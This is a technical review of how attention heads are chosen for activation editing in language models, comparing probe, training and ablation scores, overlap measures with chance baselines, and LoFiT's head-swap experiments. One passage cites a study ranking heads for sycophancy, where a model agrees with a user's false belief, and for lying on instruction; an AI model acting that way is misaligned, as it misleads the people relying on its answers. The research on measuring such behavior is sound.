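# Do the attention heads chosen to change one behavior also serve other tasks and other models?

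## Attention heads and how a set of them is chosen

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers can change a model's behavior by training it further, which alters many of its weights, or by putting instructions into the prompt. Since 2023 researchers have also worked on a narrower method, which leaves the weights alone and edits the outputs of a few dozen of the model's attention heads, a type of internal component, while the model runs. The edit usually targets one behavior, such as truthful answering. A model of moderate size has about a thousand heads, so researchers must first pick which ones to edit, and they normally do this using examples of one task in one model. Whether the same heads are useful for a second task or in a second model depends partly on what the picking procedure measured.

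### What a head computes

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes input from the stream and adds its result back. A layer contains a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, and several attention heads, which run side by side and move information between tokens.

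A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token so far. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, then applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These are the attention weights Aⱼ. Each token j also has a value vector V xⱼ, where xⱼ is the stream at that token and V is a learned matrix. The head's activation is the weighted sum z = Σⱼ Aⱼ V xⱼ. A second matrix, W, maps z up to the size of the stream, and the head adds Wz to the stream.

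Implementations usually stack the activations of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to running each head alone and adding up the results, so a researcher can edit one head without changing the others in the layer. The activation z is small, often 64 or 128 numbers compared with hundreds or tens of thousands in the stream, so two heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

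*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) reports 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers of 32 heads) and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, two widely studied open models. A set of 3% of the heads in either model is about 30 to 35 heads.

### What it means to edit one

*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) divides edits to a head's activation z into three types. An additive edit replaces z with z + v, where v is a fixed offset vector. A multiplicative edit replaces z with m ⊙ z, which multiplies each entry of z by its own factor. A hybrid edit does both. The simplest form of ablation is a multiplicative edit with every factor set to zero, so the head contributes nothing. Patching replaces z with the same head's activation on a different input.

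Because W(z + v) = Wz + Wv, the additive edit adds the constant Wv to the residual stream, whatever the head attended to. The head's own computation is unchanged. The choice of head determines the layer where Wv is added and the small subspace of the stream in which it can lie. An offset can therefore work, in principle, in a head whose ordinary function has little to do with the task, whereas a scaling factor cannot, because it only strengthens or weakens what the head already writes.

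### Selection by probe: Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known method of this kind was developed around one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, span 38 categories, and some people answer them falsely because of common misconceptions.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used these questions to look for heads related to truth in LLaMA-7B. They paired each question with its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 labeled pairs, and recorded every head's activation at the last token of each pair. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each head. The probe is a classifier, sigmoid(θ·z), that learns one weight per entry of the head's activation z and returns the probability that the answer is true. They trained each probe on four fifths of the pairs and used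 its accuracy on the remaining fifth, the validation set, as the head's selection score.

Many heads scored near 50%, no better than guessing. The best one, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. A single probe on all heads' activations together reached 84.4%, so the best head held nearly all the information about truth that a linear probe could find across the heads.

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) takes the K heads with the highest accuracy and shifts each one's activation from z to z + ασθ at every token the model generates. θ is the head's "truthful" direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is a strength that all the heads share. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing K or α, so they tried a range of values on 81 questions and settled on K = 48, just under 5% of the heads, and α = 15. If the shift is too strong, the model's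 answers become less informative because it falls back on "I have no comment". Because the shifts are constant, they add up to one fixed vector per layer, which a developer can write permanently into the layer's bias terms.

Li and colleagues took the direction θ either from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations on true and false answers. On a score that multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones, LLaMA-7B went from 30.5% to 34.8% with the probe's direction and to 42.3% with the difference of averages. A random direction gave 31.2%. They took this as a sign that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. The same caution applies to the choice of heads, because they were ranked using the probes. Selecting heads still helped, since shifting all of them instead of the top K raised the score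 to only 35.4%.

### Selection by training: LoFiT

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), short for localized fine-tuning, replaced the probe with a short round of training. The method has two steps.

In the first step, every head gets a vector A of scaling factors, one per entry of its activation z, which becomes (1 + A) ⊙ z. The factors start close to zero, and training adjusts them on at most 500 examples of the task while the original weights stay frozen. An L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the factors' absolute sizes to the training loss, pushes a factor back toward zero unless it improves the answers enough to offset the penalty. Each head's selection score is the norm of A, its overall size, and the K heads with the highest scores form the head set. Yin and colleagues selected about 3% of the heads: 16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B.

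*LoFiT* then discards the scaling factors. In the second step, it starts again from the original model, gives each selected head an offset vector, and trains only those vectors on the same examples. For Llama 2-7B, the final edit consists of 32 vectors of 128 numbers each. The public code has a separate directory for the selected heads, so one can train new offsets for one task on heads already selected for a different one.

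Yin and colleagues also tried training offsets on every head and keeping the heads with the largest offsets. This averaged 69.9% accuracy across three models and three tasks, compared with 73.4% for selecting heads by scaling factors. They suspect that selecting heads by scaling overfits less because scaling can only amplify or suppress what the model already represents.

TruthfulQA was one of the three tasks. Yin and colleagues adapted another from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which contains questions whose answers should change when a related fact does. For example, if Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as prime minister, the British prime minister has a different spouse. Yin and colleagues put the changed fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that", so their version tests reasoning from a supposition. The last task, *CLUTRR* (2019), gives the model short family stories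 and asks it to infer a relation that the story never states. It builds on a prototype in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018).

The comparison with random heads matters most for any later claim of reuse. The figures below are for Llama 2-7B. For the last three columns, Yin and colleagues trained offsets in the same way on the same number of heads, and varied only how they picked the heads. In the TruthfulQA row, a question counts as correct when the model gives the one true answer a higher probability than any false one.

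| Task | No edit | Random heads | Heads by probe accuracy | Heads by scaling norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| MQuAKE | 18.9% | 71.9% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| CLUTRR | 64.7% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 89.7% |

Most of the improvement on MQuAKE and CLUTRR comes from training offsets on almost any set of heads, and selection adds only a point or two. In Llama 2-13B, random heads beat the LoFiT heads on CLUTRR, 90.7% to 89.7%. On TruthfulQA, selected heads beat random ones by more than eleven points in the 7B model but only 2.4 in the 13B model. A head set that improves results on a new task may therefore do no more than a random set would. The two careful selection methods score about the same on all three tasks, but similar scores don't show whether they picked the same heads.

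Lai and colleagues raised a different objection to LoFiT. It picks heads by how much they gain from rescaling but then edits them by addition, so the heads it picks may not be the best ones to edit. The user must also set K by hand, and the set of heads is fixed before the edits are trained. Their method, JoLA, gives each head two gates between 0 and 1, one for an offset and one for a scaling, and trains the gates together with the edits under a penalty that closes most of them. With 200 training examples per dataset on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, JoLA averaged 70.6% on commonsense reasoning, compared with 56.2% for LoFiT and 53.7% for the unedited model. On a harder knowledge test, LoFiT scored 27.8% and the unedited model 40.0%. Lai and colleagues averaged over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the scores of a method that needs careful tuning, so these numbers reflect LoFiT's sensitivity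 to hyperparameters at least as much as its best performance.

### Selection by effect

Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of a model's components that are causally responsible for a behavior, rank heads by disturbing each one and measuring how the output changes. For fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) zeroes each head in turn, reruns the model on 300 examples, and measures how much the model's uncertainty about its verdict changes. It keeps the 100 heads with the largest average change.

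*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched heads one at a time in models that process images as well as text. Patching the best set, which had 64 heads, made the model move on to a different picture panel in 61.9% of held-out cases, against none for random heads. But the same patch had no effect when the authors froze the queries of a group of "gaze heads", which attend to the panel that the model is describing. The patched heads had worked by writing something that the gaze heads then read. A head's patching score therefore includes all of its downstream effects.

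Some scores count only a head's direct contribution to the output and leave out its effects through later parts of the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) compares a ranking of this kind with a gradient-based ranking that includes the indirect effects. The two rankings worked about equally well for steering a model, while a random half of the heads did much worse.

A selection score may therefore measure what a classifier can read from a head (ITI), what training can gain by adjusting it (LoFiT), or what the model uses when it produces its answer (ablation and patching). A classifier may be able to read from a head whether an answer is true even if no later layer uses that information. Scores with much the same purpose can also select different heads. *Gaze Heads* (2026) compares three criteria for finding the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the relevant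 part of an image. Of the three pairs of top-ten sets, one pair shared a single head and the other two shared none. Two head sets for different tasks are comparable only if the same score produced both.

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports that a small disturbance from replacing one head does not reliably predict the result of replacing many heads and then continuing to train. This is a further weakness of probe accuracy and single-head ablation, which both rank heads one at a time. LoFiT trains its scaling factors together, so a head's score depends on what the other heads already supply.

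### Base models, tuned models and reuse

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Alpaca and Vicuna are instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. ITI raised Alpaca's combined score for true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%, but Li and colleagues searched for the truthful directions separately in each model. These results therefore don't show whether the heads chosen in LLaMA-7B would have worked as well in the tuned models.

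Reuse can mean several things. Heads selected for one task may be used for another, which Yin and colleagues found reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. The behavior may also stay the same while the data change, as when Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA shifts to other question sets and saw mostly small gains. Finally, the model may change. The 18th head in Alpaca's 14th layer descends directly from the same head in LLaMA-7B, so it makes sense to ask whether it still separates true answers from false ones. Heads at the same position in independently trained models have no such connection, so *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* compares individual heads only within a single training run.

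## Measuring the overlap of two head sets

A researcher who has selected a set of heads for each of two tasks can count the heads the sets share without further experiments. The count is hard to interpret because ten shared heads may be far more than two random sets would share, or about the same, depending on the size of the sets and the number of heads available. Selection is also noisy. If a second run for the same task returns a somewhat different set, two tasks that rely on exactly the same heads will not produce identical sets either.

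### Counting shared heads

If two sets of K heads have m heads in common, the shared fraction is m/K. The Jaccard index is m/(2K − m), because the two sets together contain 2K − m different heads. For sets of equal size, a shared fraction of s therefore corresponds to a Jaccard index of s/(2 − s). For example, if two sets of 32 heads have 10 in common, the shared fraction is 31% and the Jaccard index is 10/54, or 0.19.

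Researchers do not always use these names consistently. In the appendix that compares LoFiT head sets, Yin and colleagues define "Jaccard similarity" as the number of shared heads divided by the size of one set, which is the shared fraction. A reader who mistook a value of 0.31 under this definition for a true Jaccard index would conclude that two sets of 32 heads share 15 heads instead of 10.

A reader can also make the reverse mistake and take a Jaccard index for a shared fraction. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the heads that GPT2-Medium uses for two tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence, and naming the color of an object from a list. It reports that the tasks share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. It also reports four heads that matter only for the sentence task and three that matter only for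 the color task. If those seven are the only differences, 32 is the number of heads used in either task, and 78% is a Jaccard index. The shared fraction would then be 86% of the sentence-task heads, or 89% of the color-task heads.

The choice of denominator matters whenever a method returns sets of different sizes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the heads that one selection method returned under several conditions. In one condition the method returned a single head, and in another it returned three, including that head. The shared head makes up 100% of the smaller set and 33% of the larger. The Jaccard index is 0.33, which does not show that the larger set contains the smaller one.

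Both measures also depend on a sharp cutoff. If each set contains the top 32 heads, a head that ranks 32nd for one task and 33rd for another counts as not shared, just as if it had ranked last for the second task. When the sets are small, a single head can change the score a lot. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten highest-scoring heads in base models with those in their instruction-tuned versions, and reports Jaccard indices of 0.67 to 0.82 across three model families. With ten heads per set, 0.67 means eight shared heads and 0.82 means nine, so the two ends of the range differ by one shared head.

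Ties at the cutoff can make two head sets appear to overlap more than they do. If many heads have the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule such as "lowest-numbered head first" will tend to choose the same heads in both rankings. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that the Jaccard index of top-ten head sets was high under a fixed rule and fell sharply when the researchers chose at random among tied heads. Probe accuracy is prone to ties when it is computed on few examples. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 292 examples to compute the probe accuracies with which they adjusted the heads of their language models. One more correct example changes such a score by about a third of a percentage point, so many of the thousand or so heads must be tied or nearly tied.

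### Comparing layers and full rankings

Counting identical heads ignores that neighboring heads may do similar work. Yin and colleagues therefore also computed the Earth Mover Distance between the two sets' distributions over layers, meaning the share of each set's heads in each layer. The distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of heads moved times the number of layers crossed. It equals Σₗ |F_A(l) − F_B(l)|, where F_A(l) and F_B(l) are the shares of each set's heads in layers up to l.

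Unlike with the other measures, a low value here means that the sets are similar. But two sets with no heads in common can have a distance of zero, because they can take different heads from the same layers. A distance of about one layer can also arise in very different ways. The distance is 1 if two sets of 32 heads share none and every head in one set sits one layer later than its counterpart in the other. It is 0.97 if 31 heads are identical and the last has moved from the bottom layer of a 32-layer model to the top.

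The distance also needs a baseline, because random sets are not zero layers apart. Merullo and colleagues list the ten most important heads for each of their two tasks in two larger models. Calculated from these lists, the distance is 1.9 layers in GPT2-Large, where the sets share five heads, and 7.1 layers in GPT2-XL, where they share none. Two random sets of ten heads would be about five layers apart on average in a model as deep as GPT2-Large, and six to seven in GPT2-XL. The GPT2-XL sets therefore look unrelated by every measure so far. Yet Merullo and colleagues found that five of the ten sentence-task heads play the same role in both tasks: four copy a word from the prompt and one suppresses a word. Measures that use only the positions of heads cannot detect these shared roles.

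Another approach is to drop the cutoff and correlate the selection scores of all heads for the two tasks, often with Spearman's ρ, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. But the selected heads are only about 3% of the ranking, so the result mostly describes heads that researchers would not edit.

The rank correlation ρ over all heads can understate or overstate the overlap of the top heads. If two rankings of 1,024 heads have the same top 32 and are unrelated below that, the shared fraction is 100%, but ρ is only about 0.09. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shows that the opposite can happen in real models. It ranks heads by how much their output differs between contrasting prompts, once for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and once for lying on instruction. The two rankings correlate at 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.89 in Phi-4, but the top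 sets share 25 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B and only 10 of 40 in Phi-4. Someone who wants to reuse a head set needs to know how much the top heads overlap, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that they do.

### What chance alone produces

To find the chance overlap, fix the K heads of set A and draw set B at random from the same pool of N heads. Each head in B has a probability of K/N of also being in A. B has K heads, so the expected number of shared heads is K × K/N = K²/N. The probability of sharing exactly m heads follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

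P(m) = C(K, m) · C(N − K, K − m) / C(N, K)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Llama 2-7B with K = 32, two random sets share 32²/1,024 = 1 head on average, a shared fraction of 3%. They share no heads in 36% of draws, one in 38%, two in 19%, three in 6%, and four or more in about 1.5%. Ten shared heads would occur less than once in 100 million draws.

This makes statistical significance a weak standard. Two sets of 32 heads that share only four already pass the usual 5% threshold, although the other 28 heads in each set differ. The probabilities below 10⁻¹⁴ that Pandere and colleagues report for their overlaps rule out independent random draws, but they don't measure the size of the overlap.

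Chance overlap rises quickly with K. The table gives the expected values for a model with 1,024 heads.

| Heads per set | Shared heads expected by chance | Shared fraction | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 32 | 1 | 3% | 0.016 |
| 96 | 9 | 9% | 0.049 |
| 205 | 41 | 20% | 0.11 |

Yin and colleagues used 32 heads for Llama 2-7B in some experiments and 96 in others. Ten shared heads are strong evidence that two sets are related if each set has 32 heads, but random selection would give about the same overlap if each has 96.

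*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, with function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task shown in the prompt. The overlap between the two sets increased with K, the number of heads taken of each kind. Some increase must occur for any two rankings, since both sets eventually contain every head in the model, so a rising overlap at larger K doesn't show that the two kinds of head are more closely related.

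For the same reason, an overlap that looks low may not be low compared with chance. *CASS* (2026), a study of how to merge models, selects the top 20% of heads for each task and describes the Jaccard overlap as low for many pairs of tasks. Random sets of that size have an overlap of about 0.11, so a low value has to be judged against that figure. CASS ranks heads by how much more they contribute to one task than to the average task. A head that helps every task equally therefore gets a score near zero and is left out, which lowers the overlap.

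Pandey set K to the square root of N, rounded up, so that chance always gives about one shared head. This makes counts from different models easier to compare, but not the ratio of observed to chance overlap, because the highest possible ratio is also about √N and so rises with N. For sycophancy and lying about facts, he found 13 of 15 heads shared in Gemma-2-2B and 57 of 72 in Llama-3.1-70B. The shared fraction is lower in the larger model (79%, compared with 87%), but its overlap is about 56 times chance, compared with about 12 times in the smaller one. Pandey therefore reports the shared fraction alongside the ratio.

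### Which heads were available

The formula K²/N assumes that selection was equally likely to pick any of the N heads. If some heads could not realistically have been picked, the true pool is smaller and the overlap expected by chance is higher.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) takes the 16 most important heads for individual examples of a copying task in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Its baseline for the Jaccard index is K/(2N − K), where N is the number of heads excluding "sink" heads, which send most of their attention to an uninformative token such as the first one. The baselines range from 0.031 to 0.073, which implies pools of roughly 120 to 270 heads. Excluding the sink heads raises the baseline by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, since it would be 0.021 with all 384 heads.

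Choosing both sets from the same few layers similarly raises the overlap expected by chance. If a method picks both sets of 32 heads only from the same ten layers of Llama 2-7B, the pool has 320 heads and the expected overlap is 3.2 heads instead of one. In general, if the sets have aₗ and bₗ heads in layer l, and each layer has H heads, the expected overlap given those layer counts is Σₗ aₗbₗ/H. This can also be lower than the uncorrected baseline, and it is zero if one set lies entirely in early layers and the other in late ones.

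Pandey ran a test of this kind by shuffling heads only within their layers. The overlap between sycophancy and lying about facts remained significant in all eight models he tested this way. This correction isolates the choice of individual heads, but it also removes any part of the relation that may come from the two tasks using the same layers. Whether to apply it depends on the question, so it makes sense to report both baselines.

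The choice of pool affects the expected overlap most when the pool mixes types of component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, rank attention heads together with feed-forward networks (MLP blocks). Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. With one of their scoring methods, the top 10% for a typical example has 24 components, of which 20 or more are MLP blocks. Two random sets of 24 from all 234 components would share about 2.5. But two sets that each contain 23 MLP blocks and one head must share at least 20 blocks, because there are only 26. A high overlap in such a pool may therefore be no evidence about the attention heads. A fair baseline uses random sets with the same number of components of each type as the sets being compared. Li and Subramani match types in this way when they choose random components to ablate for comparison.

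A correlation over all heads can also be high just because both tasks' scores depend on depth. Suppose a head's score for a task is the sum of a part that depends only on its layer and a part specific to the head and the task. If the layer part is the same for both tasks and the head-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from the layer. If that share is 80% (an invented number), the correlation is 0.8, yet within any one layer, the best heads for one task are no more likely than others to be the best for the other task. This could happen if heads in early layers score low on both tasks because they have not yet gathered the information that the probe detects.

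One way to check whether depth alone explains a correlation is to subtract each layer's average score before computing it. Choi and colleagues use such centered scores for some of their interventions. Their Truth Scores, which are probe accuracies for answers faithful to the context, correlate strongly between a base model and its descendants. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation, because the correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads, is close to zero. They also note that 16 of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model built on Vicuna, lie in layers 10 to 31. Those layers hold 69% of all heads, so about 14 of the 20 would fall there by chance. This is only weak evidence that the best heads are concentrated in later layers.

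### Self-overlap as the ceiling

Besides chance overlap, which is what unrelated sets would share, one can measure how much closely related sets share by running the selection twice for the same task. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, three runs under a randomized condition with different random seeds returned 8, 7 and 6 heads. The Jaccard indices of the three pairs were 0.67 (6/9), 0.56 (5/9) and 0.86 (6/7). In that setting, an index of 0.6 between two different tasks would mean that their head sets were about as similar as those from two runs for one task.

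Selection errors in either set can lower their overlap. Suppose that the same K heads matter for both tasks, and that a run for task A finds a fraction p of them while a run for task B finds a fraction q. If the misses are random, two runs for A share about p²K of these heads, two runs for B share q²K, and one run of each shares pqK. With K = 32, p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 (invented numbers), these are 26, 12 and 17 heads, so the sets for A and B share only about half of the heads even though both tasks rely on all 32. The highest overlap to expect between two tasks is the geometric mean of the overlaps between repeated runs of each task, so a researcher needs to measure both.

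Self-overlap also depends on how the selection is repeated. Yin and colleagues repeated it with two random seeds on the same dataset and got approximately the same sets. Changing the seed tests the randomness in training, but not the effect of the particular examples. In the three deterministic conditions of *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, all five seeds returned identical sets, which does not show whether new examples would have changed them. Sets for two different tasks always come from different examples, so the fairer ceiling for their overlap is the overlap between sets selected from separate samples of the same task.

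Li and Subramani show how much the selected components can depend on the individual example. They selected components separately for each of 1,000 examples per task and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. For the median combination of model and task, this circuit covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example under one scoring method and 78.4% under another. Both figures include MLP blocks, which recur across examples partly because there are few of them.

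Any comparison of head sets, including the repeat, must use the same selection score. Li and Subramani found that their two scoring methods, applied to the same task, produced circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Noise in the head scores also limits how strongly two rankings can correlate. For Qwen2.5-32B, Pandey reports a split-half reliability of 0.87, which is the correlation between head scores from two halves of the data. The sycophancy and lying rankings in the same model correlate at 0.85, so they agree about as well as the measurement allows. This comparison is approximate because the two figures may be different types of correlation, and because each half has fewer examples than the full data, which lowers its reliability.

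With both reference points, one can place an observed overlap on a scale from chance to ceiling:

(observed − chance) / (self-overlap − chance)

The following numbers are invented. Two sets of 32 heads from a model with 1,024 heads share 10 heads, and chance gives one.

| Self-overlap | Observed overlap | Position between chance and ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 28 heads | 10 heads | 9/27 = 33% |
| 16 heads | 10 heads | 9/15 = 60% |
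| 11 heads | 10 heads | 9/10 = 90% |

The shared fraction is 31% in every row. With a self-overlap of 28 heads, the selection is reliable and the tasks mostly use different heads. With a self-overlap of 11, the method barely distinguishes the two tasks, but it also barely reproduces its own choice of heads, so a score of 90% is weak evidence that the tasks share heads. The ratio also becomes unstable as the self-overlap approaches chance, because one or two heads can then change it a lot. Averaging over several pairs of runs helps, since even the three pairs in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* ranged from 0.56 to 0.86.

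## Using one task's heads for another task

Two head sets can share few heads and still be interchangeable, because an edit may work equally well on many different sets of heads. A swap test checks for this by training task A's edit on heads selected for task B, then comparing the result with those from training on A's own heads and on random heads.

### The swap test in LoFiT

Yin and colleagues ran a swap test on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, using 16, 32 and 48 heads respectively. They took the heads that LoFiT had selected for one of three tasks (TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR) and trained new offset vectors on those heads for another task, so only the choice of heads carried over. Each task can be tested with heads from the other two, which makes six swaps per model and 18 in all.

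On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads chosen for the task beat heads borrowed from another task in all three models. Borrowed heads did up to 10 percentage points worse on TruthfulQA, and in Llama 2-13B they could do worse than random heads. On CLUTRR, borrowed heads did about as well as the task's own. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is a relatively easy task that a model can adapt to without a special set of heads.

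A 10-point loss is large, but the edit keeps most of its benefit. In Llama 2-7B, offsets on TruthfulQA's own heads add 30 points and offsets on random heads add 18, so heads borrowed from another task would still do slightly better than random ones after losing 10 points. In Llama 2-13B, the task's own heads beat random heads by only 2.4 points, so borrowed heads do worse than random ones if they lose more than that.

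How much swapping heads can lower accuracy therefore depends on how much selecting them helped. The table shows accuracy with LoFiT's own heads minus accuracy with random heads, in percentage points, calculated from the scores Yin and colleagues report.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | +5.3 | +4.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2-7B | +11.5 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | +2.4 | +9.1 | −1.0 |

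Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy is 38.5% without an edit, 69.4% with offsets on random heads, 71.9% on heads chosen by probe accuracy and 73.4% on heads chosen by LoFiT. Training offsets on random heads accounts for 31 of the 35 points gained, and LoFiT's selection adds the other four. Selection helps most on TruthfulQA in the smaller Llama model and on MQuAKE in the larger one, so a result from one model is a poor guide to which tasks need their own heads in another.

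Selecting heads hardly helps on CLUTRR. The test has 450 stories, and at 90% accuracy the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so most of the differences in the last column could be noise. CLUTRR does about as well with randomly chosen heads as with heads selected for other tasks, so its good results with other tasks' heads are not evidence that the tasks share heads.

The learned offsets suggest a reason. Yin and colleagues projected some of them onto the model's vocabulary to see which words each offset makes more likely. Several CLUTRR offsets in Llama 2-7B pointed to words such as "cousin", "uncle" and "ancestor". One was in the last layer, where almost no computation remains before the output, so it raises the probability of family words whatever the story is about. This can help on a test that accepts only the exact name of a relation, and offsets on many different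 heads could probably have the same effect. Other offsets may do more, since CLUTRR also requires identifying the right relation.

### Why borrowed heads can do worse than random ones

Yin and colleagues take the worse-than-random results as a sign that the selected heads may have very specific functions. The heads' positions could also explain these results, because LoFiT's heads for a task cluster in neighboring layers, whereas uniformly random heads are scattered across the model. Two other selection methods did far worse than random on TruthfulQA in Llama 2-13B, although both used examples from that task. Picking heads from the layers with the best probe accuracy gave 31.5%, and picking the heads with the largest trained offsets gave 40.1%, compared with 29.1% for the unedited model.

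With 48 heads to choose and 40 heads per layer, the first of these methods puts nearly all the edits into one or two layers. Its result may show only that concentrating the edits this way works badly. Heads borrowed from MQuAKE could also fail on TruthfulQA because they sit in unsuitable layers, when other heads in the right layers would have worked. A useful control would be a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the borrowed set. Yin and colleagues tried random sets with equal numbers from every layer, and sets that favored important layers. Both did worse than uniform sampling, so they kept uniform sampling as the baseline.

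### Overlap between the three tasks

Yin and colleagues also found that, in every model, the sets for two different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. This is more than random sets would share, but far less than sets from two runs for the same task share. If each set holds 3% of the heads, as in the swap test, "less than a third" means at most 5 of 16 heads in Gemma-7B, 10 of 32 in Llama 2-7B and 15 of 48 in Llama 2-13B. Random sets would share about one head in each model.

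In the two Llama models, the heads for different tasks also peak in clearly different layers. The Earth Mover Distance between two tasks' sets is relatively large, and in some cases one task's set is further from another's than from a random set. Gemma-7B has a different layer pattern, so knowing where a task's heads lie in one model family does not help much in locating them in another.

These counts do not predict the outcome of the swaps. Every pair of tasks has a low overlap, yet accuracy falls little on CLUTRR with borrowed heads and falls more on the other two tasks. No overlap measure could have shown this difference, because the number of heads two tasks share is the same in both directions. CLUTRR loses little accuracy with TruthfulQA's heads, for example, but TruthfulQA loses more with CLUTRR's.

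An average overlap is also a poor guide to how many heads a particular pair of tasks shares. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) selected heads for different tasks in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. It calls the overlaps relatively low but reports a range of 5% to 74%, so a developer would need the figure for their specific tasks.

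### Limits of the LoFiT experiment

The experiment covers three tasks, but one barely depends on which heads are selected, so in practice the evidence that heads are task-specific comes from TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. Each was tested in three models with heads chosen for two other tasks. All three tasks are in English and have short inputs and answers.

Yin and colleagues also used a different loss for TruthfulQA than for the other tasks. For MQuAKE and CLUTRR they used the standard loss, which rewards the model for producing the reference answer. For TruthfulQA they used direct preference optimization, which rewards the model for favoring a true answer over a false one. The heads that suit TruthfulQA may therefore suit this type of training as much as they suit truthfulness. Selecting TruthfulQA heads under both losses and comparing the two sets would show how much of the swap penalty comes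 from the loss.

The selection settings also differ between tasks. In Llama 2-7B, the penalty that pushes scaling factors toward zero was ten times as strong for CLUTRR as for TruthfulQA, and the learning rate was a tenth as high. These settings may explain some of the difference between the two head sets. Llama 2-13B gives the cleanest comparison because all three tasks used the same penalty and learning rate for selection, and the result below random came from that model. Yin and colleagues then tuned the learning rate for the offsets separately for each task. If they tuned it on the task's own heads, borrowed heads had a slight disadvantage, because another rate might have suited them better.

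The reported accuracies are averages over two random seeds. Yin and colleagues judged the swaps with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test questions and recomputes the difference between two edits on the same questions. This accounts for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for variation in which heads would be selected with a different training sample. With 18 swaps, about one would also reach the 5% level by chance even if borrowed heads were just as good.

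The penalty for using another task's heads may also depend on how many heads are edited. The swap test used only 3% sets. An edit that small has few parameters, so a poor choice of heads is probably harder to make up for. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, accuracy kept rising as Yin and colleagues edited more heads, up to 10% or 20% of the total. The penalty could be smaller for 10% sets, which they recommend as the best balance between accuracy and size.

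### How much the edit itself matters

In LoFiT, training can partly compensate for badly chosen heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested how far this goes on TruthfulQA, using the 16 heads in Alpaca-7B with the highest probe accuracy. When the vectors that Inference-Time Intervention computes from activations were added, these heads clearly beat 16 random sets of the same size. Random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

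Wang and Veitch then replaced the computed vectors with trained ones, using a loss that favors true answers over false ones. With these edits, random heads often made the model's written answers as truthful and informative as the selected heads did. Both came close to a version trained without any restriction on heads. They also trained edits on 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five worked about as well as the unrestricted version, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

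Their edit is more flexible than a LoFiT offset. Its direction is fixed, but its strength varies with the activations of all the heads in the layer, including unselected ones. Even a "single-head" edit, which adds its vector through one head, therefore uses information from the whole layer. This makes it easier for random heads to succeed, so the result may not hold for constant offsets like LoFiT's.

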